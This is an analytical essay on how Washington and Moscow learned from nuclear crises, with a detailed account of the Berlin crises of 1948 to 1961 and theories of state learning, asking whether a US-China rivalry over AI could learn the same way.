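# What Cold War nuclear crises taught Washington and Moscow, and whether AI rivals could learn the same way

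## The four crises, the AI rivalry and the argument that links them

Between 1948 and 1983, several confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union could have ended in nuclear war. The main ones were the long contest over Berlin, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American nuclear alert of October 1973 and the war scare around Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. Many scholars hold that these episodes changed what leaders in Washington and Moscow believed about nuclear weapons and about each other, and that this learning helped keep the peace. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence, and people who worry about that competition often look to the Cold War for guidance. How much it can guide them depends on how the earlier rivals learned and whether AI rivals would have the same chance to learn.

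### Deterrence, alerts and crises

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from doing something by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which works only if the opponent believes that the other side could and would strike back after being attacked. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack second-strike capability. Submarines at sea provide it most reliably because they are hard to find. Missiles in hardened silos and bombers ready to take off at short notice are less certain to survive. When both rivals have second-strike capability, neither can avoid destruction by striking first. This is called mutual assured destruction. Strategic stability is a broader term. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines its traditional sense as the condition in which rivals deter each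 other and have no incentive to escalate during a conflict.

In the 1950s, before the superpowers reached that position, each had a strong reason to strike first if it thought an attack was coming, the Stanford historian Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. An American first strike might have destroyed a large part of the Soviet force, which gave the Soviet Union a reason not to wait. Some analysts feared a spiral in which one side would attack only because it expected the other to. No such spiral began, partly, Holloway argues, because striking first on warning requires accurate warning, and a government that acts on a false one starts the war it wanted to avoid. Neither side thought it could escape retaliation, even though by 1962 the United States had over 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300.

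Governments raise the readiness of their forces when they expect trouble. The American scale, DEFCON (defense readiness condition), runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. Commands can be at different levels. In the Cuban crisis, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 while most other American forces stayed at 3. Soviet forces had their own scale. An alert protects weapons against surprise attack and so helps preserve second-strike capability. But loaded bombers and submarines leaving port look much the same from outside whether a government is preparing to retaliate or to attack.

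Scholars usually define an international crisis as a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to something basic, believe they have little time to respond, and think war has become much more likely. Because this definition depends on what leaders perceive, one side can be in a crisis while the other carries on as normal, and some historians think this happened in 1983.

### A short chronology, 1945 to 1991

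- **1945:** American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin signed the decree that turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme.
- **1948–1961:** The Soviet Union twice challenged the Western position in Berlin, with a blockade in 1948–49 and with Khrushchev's ultimatums of 1958 and 1961, until the Berlin Wall gave both sides an arrangement they could live with.
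- **1949:** The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August, ended the American monopoly several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.
- **1952–1955:** Both countries built hydrogen bombs, and one device that the United States tested in 1954 was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.
- **1962:** Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade the island and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.
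- **1963–1972:** The two governments set up a direct communications link, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests and concluded the first limits on strategic arms.
- **1973:** During the October war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington put its forces worldwide on DEFCON 3 after Moscow hinted that it might send troops to Egypt on its own.
- **1983:** NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer, and some Soviet officials feared, to a degree that historians still dispute, that the exercise was cover for a real attack.
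- **1987–1991:** Treaties abolished the superpowers' intermediate-range land-based missiles and cut their long-range arsenals, and in December 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The rivalry over AI

In the AI rivalry, the United States and China are competing over the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their military use. A single general-purpose system can write software, translate, analyse intelligence reports and help design the next system. Much of the debate is about two further stages, and there is no agreed test for either. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would far surpass them.

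Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to decide and act faster than their adversaries. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

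The AI rivalry is less clearly a race than American politicians tend to assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but they find no comparable public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Their evidence includes Washington's repeated loosening of limits on chip exports to China, but this point has weakened since November 2026, when the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access again, including through rented computers abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). They worry more that talk of a race could start one,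 since China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States already is. "Rivalry" is therefore the safer word, and it is enough for the comparison with the Cold War.

### The nuclear analogy and its main limit

The comparison is popular with historians as well as strategists. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likens the present competition to the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a détente built on AI arms control, preferably before AI leads to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

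Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, systematically reviewed this research in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history or strategy, and kept 43 studies. She sorts them into four groups by the problem they address: the bomb's earliest years, when scientists tried secrecy and diplomats tried international control; deterrence and arms races; whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency; and, in a newer group, domestic safety rules modelled on nuclear power regulation. None of the groups is about learning from crises. The closest she comes to that subject is a point from Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common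 interest in limiting the spread of the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely before the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

The review's main caution is that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. For this reason, Hatz reports, scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, while accepting that an arms race in military applications could take place within it. Holloway argues that the bomb helped to contain the Cold War because it was so clearly in a category of its own that everyone could recognise its use as a threshold on the way to general war. AI has no obvious threshold of that kind because hospitals, banks and armies all use it every day, so two governments that wanted to avoid crossing one would first have to agree where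 it was.

Hatz still sees uses for the analogy. Nuclear history supplies concepts, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. Comparing the two cases can also show where they differ, and therefore which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The argument below uses the analogy in this last way.

### The learning argument

The learning argument has four premises.

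1. After 1962 the superpowers handled their crises more safely than before.
2. They did so because they had learned.
3. That learning needed danger that both sides could see, time in which to absorb it, and crises that both sides survived.
4. The AI rivalry offers less of all three.

The conclusion is that Washington and Beijing cannot count on learning the way Washington and Moscow did, though they still might.

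Premise 1 is close to conventional wisdom. Purview's *Managing the Next Great Power Crisis*, published on a US Defense Department site, describes a common belief that the Cold War stayed fairly cold because the superpowers managed a series of crises well. Holloway calls Cuba a turning point that drove home how dangerous crises are and that governments should avoid them. But Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* lists three close calls with nuclear war, and two of them, a false alarm in September 1983 and Able Archer, came two decades after Cuba. Crises may have become rarer without becoming much safer. The sections on Berlin, Cuba, 1973 and 1983 cover the evidence on this premise.

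Premise 2 is a causal claim, and other explanations are possible. Both sides acquired better second-strike forces in the same years, which would have reduced the temptation to strike first even if nobody had changed their mind. Luck is another possible explanation. There was only one Cold War, and nobody can rerun it without the learning to see how it would have ended. Hatz notes that scholars who draw AI lessons from nuclear history acknowledge this problem themselves. The sections on what it means for a state to learn, on false lessons, and on learning, circumstances and luck discuss these rival explanations.

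Holloway's account makes premise 3 look too simple. By the mid-1950s, he argues, the leaders of the nuclear powers already thought nuclear war unacceptable, each knew that the others thought so, and each knew that the others knew. They reached this belief without a Cuban crisis, after reports on the hydrogen bomb tests had shaken them. At the Geneva summit of 1955, Eisenhower made a point of explaining fallout to the Soviet leaders. Leaders therefore learned a good deal from visible danger alone, but they did not learn caution in a confrontation. Khrushchev shared the belief that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still thought he could win a war of nerves over Berlin, because he expected the other side to be frightened too. On this reading, leaders learned only from Cuba that a crisis could run out of control even when neither side wanted war. The section on survivable and instructive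 crises discusses what a crisis must be like to teach this.

The case for premise 4 starts with visibility. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that the effect of the first atomic bombs was immediate and obvious to everyone, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing may be able to tell when the other has reached superintelligence. He adds that deterrence theory developed slowly, around arsenals that governments tightly controlled and could physically measure. On the question of time, Rendall and colleagues note that the superpowers took decades to develop their imperfect procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI more advanced than people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that a race would also shorten the time available for calming crises and reaching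 agreements. As for crises that both sides survive, Liao expects AI mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. That would be learning of a sort, but nobody can say in advance how much harm it would involve.

Rehman also presents some of the case for the other side. He cites Jeffrey Ding's research on technologies such as electricity, which took years or decades to spread through economies. If AI spreads the same way, governments may have more time than the pace of new models suggests. The sections on visible and disputed danger, on time, and on what Washington and Beijing have learned from their own crises assess this premise.

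The conclusion depends more on some premises than on others. If premise 2 is false and luck kept the peace, AI rivals have no proven habit of learning to rely on, and the outlook is worse than the argument claims. The outlook is better if premise 3 is false. A shortage of survivable crises matters much less if governments can learn what they need from tests, simulations or other people's accidents, as Eisenhower and Churchill partly did from reports on a hydrogen bomb test. The section on learning without living through a crisis examines that possibility.

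## What it means for a state to learn

If the superpowers behaved more safely after 1962 because they had learned, the beliefs of their leaders or officials must have changed. Safer behaviour alone does not show this, since a government may also become cautious because it is short of money or has new leaders. The argument that they learned therefore needs a definition of learning that a government can fail to meet.

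### Beliefs, experience and policy

Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, gives the usual definition of learning as a change in beliefs, or in the degree of confidence in them, that results from observing and interpreting experience. His definition also includes new skills and procedures that arise in the same way. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, still used this definition when they compared India and Pakistan.

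Interpretation matters as much as experience. Levy cites social psychology research which finds that people interpret events largely through theories they already hold. Suppose two leaders watch a rival put its bombers on alert, and both think the rival is twice as likely to do this if it plans to attack as if it does not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, each leader should double their odds of an attack. A leader who started at 10 per cent ends at about 18, and one who started at 50 per cent ends at about 67. Their estimates are now further apart, even though they saw the same alert and reasoned in the same way.

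Real leaders are less orderly than this, and Levy sees a conceptual problem in assuming otherwise. If leaders simply applied the formula, the evidence alone would explain their conclusions, with no role for their own thinking. "Learning" would then mean little more than adjusting to circumstances.

Levy also separates beliefs about a particular situation from beliefs about cause and effect. If a president decides that the Soviet leader is more cautious than he had thought, Levy calls that diagnostic learning. Causal learning would be deciding that nuclear alerts make war more likely, whoever the Soviet leader is. The causal belief is probably more useful to pass on, since the diagnostic one goes out of date when the rival changes leaders.

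A state adapts, rather than learns, when it changes its behaviour to fit new circumstances but keeps the same beliefs. In George Breslauer and Philip Tetlock's collection *Learning in U.S. and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1991), Steven Weber argues that Moscow did this, and Doğan summarises his argument in *Explaining the Long Peace*. The Soviet Union had challenged the United States over Cuba despite being far behind in nuclear weapons, which led American officials to doubt that nuclear superiority was worth much. On Weber's account, Soviet thinking did not shift in the same way. Moscow still believed that war might be avoidable but that, if war came, the stronger side would win. It signed agreements in the 1960s because they served aims it already had.

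Weber's reading is compatible with Holloway's, despite some tension between them. Holloway holds that Soviet leaders had thought nuclear war unacceptable since the mid-1950s, but a government can regard a war as a catastrophe and still keep planning to win it.

Learning can also leave policy unchanged, so anyone who looks only at conduct will miss it. A leader may change his mind but lack the votes, the money or the military's obedience to act on it. Or he may come out of a crisis more certain that the old policy was right, which counts as learning under Levy's definition.

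### Changing the means or changing the goals

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, drew the best-known distinction in the study of nuclear learning. In simple learning, new information leads a government to change its means but not its goals. In complex learning, the government sees that its goals conflict with one another, or that it had misunderstood cause and effect, and it revises its priorities. For example, a government that moves its missiles from fixed sites onto trains to protect them has done simple learning. The learning is complex if the government concludes that protecting its missiles is not enough, because a rival that fears losing its own may fire them early, and so begins to care whether the rival feels secure.

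Levy traces the idea to the political scientist Karl Deutsch in 1963 and notes the parallel with single-loop and double-loop learning, terms from the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Argyris liked to explain them with a thermostat. It does single-loop learning when it switches the heating on in a cold room. Double-loop learning would mean questioning whether the temperature setting was right.

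Scholars don't always use these terms consistently. Khan and Jacobs found that some of the South Asia scholars they worked with said "adaptation" when they meant simple learning. The two are worth keeping apart because simple learning requires someone to come to believe that a different means will work better, whereas adaptation is a change of means without a change of belief. In *Policy Learning*, Zaki likewise describes decades of wider research on how governments learn as a minefield of overlapping labels.

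Complex learning is not always better than simple learning, and simple learning can do harm. Khan and Jacobs give the example of Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons. Developing them may have been correct simple learning, since they answer a tactical problem. But it may have been a mistake for stability between Pakistan and India, because the weapons can make both countries less secure.

### Nye's five areas

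Nye wanted to know whether learning had produced rules between the superpowers. Scholars in his field use the term "regime" for a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures on which the parties' expectations converge. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, had doubted that any regime governed superpower security. He argued that narrow self-interest explained most of the restraint, that the precedents were ambiguous, and that states would break the rules when their power or interests changed. Nye conceded that no overall regime existed, but replied that security was made up of smaller issues, and that on several of these the two governments largely agreed about what each should and should not do. He examined five areas and found different degrees of learning.

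Both sides soon accepted the same facts about the destructive power of nuclear weapons, but they disagreed, even among themselves, about what followed. Nye quotes a Soviet general, Talenskii, who concluded in 1965 that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. A lieutenant colonel named Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would weaken the will to fight. Nye also quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suspected that American restraint owed more to moral feeling and worries about public relations than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis was right, some of the caution that looks like a result of nuclear learning had other causes.

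The evidence of learning is stronger for control problems, which are the risks that a weapon goes off by accident, that someone fires one without authority, or that a conflict escalates against the leaders' wishes. In 1963 the two governments set up the hot line, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. American engineers also developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop a crew from arming a weapon without authorisation. Either side could install such locks without a treaty, and they protected the rival's cities as well as its own, so each side had reason to hope that the other would install them.

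The rules on proliferation became firm, but the evidence that the superpowers learned is less clear. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and in 1985 Gorbachev praised the arrangements around it as an effective instrument of peace. But Doğan points out that by the time of the treaty, China had tested a bomb, in October 1964, France was making progress, and West Germany and Japan looked like possible nuclear powers. In those circumstances, a government could want fewer nuclear neighbours without having changed any of its beliefs about nuclear weapons.

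Arms race stability concerns whether one side's new weapons lead the other to build more. The lessons officials had to learn here were less obvious. Missile defences, for instance, could leave both countries worse off, because each would build extra missiles to get through the other's defences. Doğan judges that by 1969 the superpowers had regimes for proliferation and for control problems, but only the basis of one for arms control. Later progress was partial. Nye cites a March 1970 news report that a Senate committee wanted to stop testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads, but the limits the two governments agreed in 1972 did not restrict such warheads.

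Deterrent force structure means the choice of weapons and where to keep them. Much of the learning here was simple. A Pentagon official told Nye in 1987 that the US Air Force had watched the Soviet Union keep its new rail-mobile missile, the SS-24, in garrisons, and had come to think that doing so might be safe enough. This was simple learning because the Air Force had found a better way to do what it already wanted to do.

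If we judge learning by the rules that followed, it went furthest on control problems and perhaps proliferation, and least far on force structure. This order makes some sense, because neither side loses any military advantage by setting up a hot line, while one side might lose a good deal by accepting a rule about which missiles to build. The superpowers could therefore learn a lot about avoiding accidents while still competing hard over their arsenals.

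Nye thought that learning helped create regimes and that regimes in turn encouraged more learning. According to Doğan, regimes can do this by giving each party information about how the others behave and making cheating easier to detect. Officials who meet every few months to negotiate also find out how the other side reasons. None of this fully answers Jervis, since two governments might keep a rule purely because it suited them both that year. So a rule between rivals is a reason to look for learning, but the evidence of learning has to come from elsewhere.

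### Facts, inferences and shared lessons

Jeffrey Knopf added several distinctions in *The Concept of Nuclear Learning* (Nonproliferation Review, 2012), including one between learning basic facts about nuclear weapons and inferring what those facts imply. Khan and Jacobs borrow this distinction. Their example of a fact is the effects of a nuclear explosion, and their example of an inference is what it means to use nuclear weapons for political purposes.

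People can quickly agree on the facts of an event and still disagree about what follows from them. Bernard Brodie and William Borden both understood what had happened to Hiroshima. In 1946 Brodie, an American strategist, argued that the main purpose of armed forces must from then on be to prevent wars. That same year Borden, who had flown bombers in the Second World War, argued that the United States should prepare to fight and win a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's forces.

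Knopf also asks whether groups can learn or only individuals can, and whether the word "learning" should imply approval. He does not think any answer is best for every purpose. But he argues that analysts who want to make nuclear war less likely should consider whether learning is shared across national borders.

Two rivals can both learn from a crisis and be in more danger afterwards. One government may conclude that its opponent backs down when pressed, while the other may conclude that it backed down too early and must stand firm next time. Each inference is reasonable given what that government saw, but together they make the next crisis worse. Shared learning requires compatible, though not necessarily identical, beliefs, and each side must know that the other holds them. A government that has become cautious for moral reasons can live safely beside one that has become cautious out of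 fear, provided each can tell that the other is cautious.

According to Weber, Washington revised its beliefs after Cuba and Moscow mostly did not, so the learning was not shared. Doğan dates the main Soviet learning to the mid-1980s, under Gorbachev. If that is right, the two countries kept the peace for more than twenty years with a good deal of adaptation on one side. That would weaken the claim that peace requires shared learning, but it would not show that going without it is safe.

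### How a lesson outlives the person who learned it

States have no minds, so "a state learns" must be shorthand for something that people do. In Levy's account, someone in the government sees the result of a policy, changes his or her beliefs, and then persuades the organisation to change its procedures. The new procedures change what the organisation does, which produces a new outcome for people to interpret.

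Procedures allow a lesson to last. Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as learning by turning inferences from history into routines, which include rules, strategies and technologies as well as shared beliefs. Routines do not depend on particular people, so they can survive a large turnover of staff. Governments need such routines because their leaders can leave office soon after a crisis. Kennedy died thirteen months after the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him within two years of it, so whatever the two men had learned had to survive in other people and in procedures.

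A lesson can get lost at each of these steps. Subordinates may keep quiet about what went wrong. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's finding that the American government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched invasion of Cuba in 1961, partly because officials who told the truth put themselves at risk. A leader may learn the lesson but fail to change the bureaucracy. Levitt and March add that organisations distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either. A crisis that came very close to war but ended peacefully may therefore be recorded as a success.

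Even a lesson that becomes a routine can decay. The rule may remain after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, and a successor who has never felt the danger may see it only as an inconvenience. The hot line is fairly safe from this because the equipment is there and someone has to staff it, but nothing similar protects a president's private conviction that ultimatums are dangerous.

But turnover sometimes helps. Doğan describes how American and Soviet scientists had exchanged ideas about arms control since the late 1950s, at the Pugwash conferences and through other networks. When Gorbachev took office in 1985, people from these networks gained access to the leadership and helped redefine Soviet policy. They had kept certain ideas alive outside the government until a leader wanted them. In remarks that Khan and Jacobs reproduce, Peter Lavoy accepts that governments rarely learn and names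 two conditions for complex learning: leaders who challenge basic assumptions, and organisations that reward people for doing so.

### Whether "learning" is only a word of praise

People seldom say a government has learned something when they dislike the result. Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Learning*, for example, calls China the most interesting case of nuclear learning because Beijing rejected the American and Soviet model early on and settled for a minimal deterrent. That choice may have been wise, but if China never believed in a large arsenal, its beliefs did not change. Calling it learning would require evidence that Chinese leaders reached their conclusion by watching the superpowers.

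Some scholars count only change for the better as learning. Etheredge, for example, requires that learning make beliefs more accurate and policy more effective. This fits ordinary English, in which nobody can learn that Paris is in Spain. But it requires the analyst to know which beliefs about deterrence are accurate, and specialists have argued about that since 1945. An analyst's view of arms control will then determine whether they find that the Soviet Union learned when it signed treaties or when it built more missiles.

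Levy prefers the neutral sense. He argues that the point of studying learning is to explain why policy changes, and that mistaken lessons change policy too. Truman in Korea, Eden at Suez and Johnson in Vietnam all appealed to the lesson of Munich, that giving way to an aggressor invites more aggression, with varying success. Ernst Haas, another theorist of learning, wanted to ban ideas of effectiveness and therapy from the discussion.

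The neutral sense is the better one here, but it counts any change of belief drawn from experience as learning, so showing that the superpowers learned does not show that they became safer. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan (2022) report an argument that crises like Cuba made the superpowers focus on avoiding escalation. They contrast this with a chapter by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, who argue that states in the present nuclear era may try to win crises instead of avoiding them. A government could reach either view by reflecting on experience. Premise 2 therefore requires that leaders came to see confrontations as more dangerous, or found better ways to control them, and acted accordingly.

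### Four questions to ask of a crisis

The definitions reduce to four questions.

1. **Whose belief changed?** The answer should name a leader, a group of officials or an organisation. "Moscow learned" is too vague, because Talenskii and Rybkin were both in Moscow.
2. **What evidence shows it?** Private records from before and after the crisis are best. Public speeches are weak evidence because leaders have other reasons for making them, and later conduct cannot serve here, since it is what the learning is supposed to explain.
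3. **Did conduct change because of it?** The change should come after the new belief and fit its content, and it should be hard to explain by new weapons, new leaders or a shortage of money.
4. **Did the rival learn something compatible?** If it did, each side also needed some way of knowing this about the other.

Few crises will meet every criterion. Levy warns that measuring how people's beliefs are organised takes a lot of time and data, and governments keep the most useful records secret for decades.

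The 2001–02 standoff between India and Pakistan, when both countries mobilised their armies, illustrates these questions. According to Khan and Jacobs, India concluded that a long mobilisation could prevent a surprise attack and push Pakistan into changing its policies. Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and its nuclear weapons had deterred India. This only half answers the first question, who learned, because Khan and Jacobs mostly attribute the lessons to countries rather than people. They have better access to evidence than most outsiders because some contributors to their project had helped to shape their countries' nuclear decisions, although those contributors may also be inclined to defend those decisions. Conduct did change, at least in India. Khan and Jacobs trace its Cold Start doctrine, a plan for fast and limited conventional attacks, to the standoff.

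The case is less convincing on the fourth question. Khan and Jacobs find some compatible learning, in that Pakistan learned more about India's resolve and India learned more about how Pakistan's nuclear weapons limited it. But each side also concluded that its own pressure had worked. Both may have been wrong, because American intervention helped defuse almost all their crises in that decade. India's Cold Start doctrine and Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons developed alongside each other in the next decade.

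## Unwritten rules of conduct and the Berlin crises, 1948 to 1961

Several of the rules that Nye found between the superpowers ended up in treaties. Washington and Moscow also kept to limits that neither had signed. These are a harder test of learning, because a government can discover an unwritten limit only by watching its rival. The Berlin crises gave both governments years of practice at this, and they also provide a baseline for the argument that learning made crises safer from 1962 onward. If the unwritten rules were already working by 1961, the superpowers cannot have learned them from the Cuban missile crisis.

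### What makes a limit a tacit rule

A tacit rule is a limit on conduct that both rivals observe without having agreed to it in writing. Governments that disagree about a treaty can argue from the same text, but each government has to work out for itself that a tacit limit exists and where it lies.

A norm is a standard that people think they ought to meet. According to Holloway, Eisenhower complained in 1953 that the taboo around atomic weapons would somehow have to go. That taboo was a norm, since allies and the public would have condemned him for breaking it whatever Moscow did. A tacit rule, by contrast, can rest on self-interest alone, as long as each side expects the other to keep it too.

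A tacit rule is hard to distinguish from a regularity of behaviour. American and Soviet soldiers never fought each other in Brazil, but not because a rule prevented it. To show that a rule existed, we need a case in which one side had a reason to cross the limit but didn't, or crossed it and tried to hide that it had.

Rivals also need some shared knowledge to recognise a limit. Kratochwil, in *Historical Analogies*, explains that the conventions of the old European state system gave statesmen shared assumptions for judging an opponent's moves. The rise of two powers from the edges of that system changed international politics, so Washington and Moscow had to develop many of these assumptions themselves.

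### Gaddis's five rules

In a 1986 essay on the "long peace", his name for the absence of war between the great powers since 1945, Gaddis identified five rules that the superpowers had come to follow:

1. Respect spheres of influence, which means not using force to take away the other side's allies.
2. Avoid direct combat between American and Soviet forces, even when their allies are fighting.
3. Treat nuclear weapons as a last resort.
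4. Prefer a predictable anomaly to an unpredictable remedy. An awkward arrangement is tolerable if an attempt to fix it might start a war.
5. Do not undermine the rival's leadership, for example by exploiting the confusion after a leader's death.

Gaddis meant more than a pattern of behaviour, and a review, *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, quotes him as seeing a growing commitment on both sides to a "game" played "by the rules". But he drew up his list after four decades without a war, and nobody would have drawn it up if tanks had opened fire in Berlin. The rules are also loose enough to fit a lot of aggressive behaviour. Stanley Hoffmann argued in 1987, according to the Carnegie Council, that the superpowers' rules preserved order by embracing competition between them. A fair test is therefore whether leaders at the time acted as if they knew of the limits.

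### The blockade and the airlift, 1948–49

After the war, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In June 1948, after the Western powers introduced a new currency, Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until he lifted the blockade in May 1949.

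Each side left it to the other to fire first. American troops could have reopened the roads to Berlin only by being ready to shoot their way through, and Soviet pilots could have stopped the airlift only by attacking unarmed transport planes. Both sides had a reason to use force and neither did, which is what we would expect if they were following a rule against direct combat. But this early in the Cold War, ordinary prudence would explain their restraint equally well.

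Despite this restraint, Truman sent a nuclear signal in July 1948 by moving B-29 bombers to Europe. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy in those years. The aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, but Truman wanted Stalin to understand that the United States would use such bombs to defend Western Europe if necessary.

Stalin learned that the Western powers would stay in Berlin, and they learned that they could do so even though they had no hope of defending the city militarily. According to Fred Kempe, the president of the Atlantic Council, who wrote a book on Berlin in 1961, the American general who led the airlift, Lucius Clay, became convinced that the Soviets would back down once they believed in American resolve.

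Soviet conduct in the next crisis is consistent with a modest amount of simple learning. Moscow still wanted the Western powers out of Berlin, but it did not try a full blockade again. Between the two crises, Washington also showed some restraint. Eisenhower refused to intervene when revolts broke out in East Germany in 1953 and in Hungary and Poland in 1956 (essay published by The Republic of Agora, 2023). His administration disliked Soviet control of Eastern Europe, so its restraint went against its own wishes and is good evidence for the rule on spheres of influence.

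### Khrushchev's ultimatum, 1958

Khrushchev went into the confrontation over Berlin believing that nuclear threats worked, even when they were bluffs. He drew this lesson from the Suez crisis of November 1956, when he threatened Britain and France with missile attacks he could not carry out and the British called off their operation the next day. Holloway notes that most historians attribute the British decision far more to American financial pressure.

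On 27 November 1958, Khrushchev announced that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany within six months and so end the Western powers' rights in Berlin. They would then have to deal with a government they did not recognise, or force their way past it. He warned Washington that only madmen would start a world war to preserve Western privileges in the city. The problem with this argument, Holloway observes, was that it would be just as mad to start a world war to end those privileges.

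Eisenhower used this symmetry. He consistently denied that a war in Europe could stay conventional, so that Khrushchev would gain nothing from the Soviet Union's overwhelming conventional forces around West Berlin. By March 1959, Khrushchev had dropped the deadline.

Khrushchev's war of nerves and Eisenhower's reply both relied on the dread of nuclear war that the two leaders shared. Despite the rule that nuclear weapons are a last resort, both men used the fear of them long before other options had run out.

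At the Vienna summit in June 1961, Khrushchev gave Kennedy a new ultimatum on Berlin, again with a six-month deadline. He would hardly have repeated the demand if he had concluded that ultimatums fail. Holloway argues that he hoped Kennedy would be more open to pressure than Eisenhower. In Levy's terms, Khrushchev had revised a diagnostic belief, about the man he was facing, but kept his causal belief that pressure works.

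### Vienna and the Wall, 1961

Kennedy also stood firm, but he wanted more options than Eisenhower's threat of general war had allowed. He sent more troops to Germany and had officials explore a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. So he was still considering the use of nuclear weapons over Berlin, even if only as a last resort.

Meanwhile, East Germans were leaving for the West through Berlin in large numbers. In August 1961, Khrushchev decided to close the border with a wall, and he never signed the treaty. The Wall ran along the edge of the Soviet sector and left the Western garrisons and their access routes alone, and Kennedy let it stand.

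The Wall is the best example in the Berlin crises of the rule that the superpowers should tolerate an anomaly when removing it would risk war. A walled-off Western enclave inside a communist state was an awkward arrangement that both leaders would have liked to change. But Khrushchev gave up on making West Berlin a "free city" without Western troops, and Kennedy gave up on free movement across the city, because pursuing either aim risked war. Khrushchev learned that the Western powers would not fight over East Berlin, while Kennedy learned that Khrushchev would settle for much less than he had demanded. The people of East Germany suffered under the arrangement, and it is easy to see why Hoffmann judged the superpowers' rules ethically flawed.

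### The tanks at Checkpoint Charlie, October 1961

The next confrontation started when East German border police began demanding identity papers from Allied civilians driving into the Soviet sector, contrary to the established four-power procedure. Clay, back in Berlin as Kennedy's special representative, applied his lesson from 1948. He sent the civilians through with armed escorts, backed by tanks, and each time the East German guards gave way.

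Khrushchev then ordered his forces to match the Americans tank for tank. Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Theater of the Cold War* describes how the standoff developed on 27 October. American tanks drove up to the crossing and left. Ten Soviet tanks then appeared there for the first time and left after a few minutes, and then both groups came back. Shortly after six in the evening they were facing each other, less than a hundred yards apart. The tanks were combat-ready, according to Hendrix's *Standoff in Berlin, October 1961* (2010).

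The two governments misread each other. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, Moscow mistook the American tanks for an attempt to break through the Wall. The Americans also disagreed among themselves. When Clay heard that twenty more Soviet tanks were coming, which would equal the number the Americans had in the city, he told Kennedy that the exact match proved the Soviets did not intend to act. Kennedy could see that if the Soviets sent still more, Clay would have no tanks left to match them.

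Kempe writes that Khrushchev had the tanks' national markings covered and put the crews in plain black uniforms so that he could deny they were Soviet. The disguise suggests he knew that pointing Soviet guns at American soldiers was close to a limit.

Kennedy looked for a way out in private. He contacted Khrushchev through his ambassador in Moscow and through his brother Robert, the attorney general, who had been meeting Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, for about six months. Robert Kennedy did not record the details. An unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, says he offered to withdraw the American tanks if the Soviet ones left, and added that the two leaders could then have a useful exchange of views. The National Security Archive confirms the main point, that the leaders privately agreed the Soviet tanks would leave first. These left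 at 10:30 the next morning, and the American tanks half an hour later.

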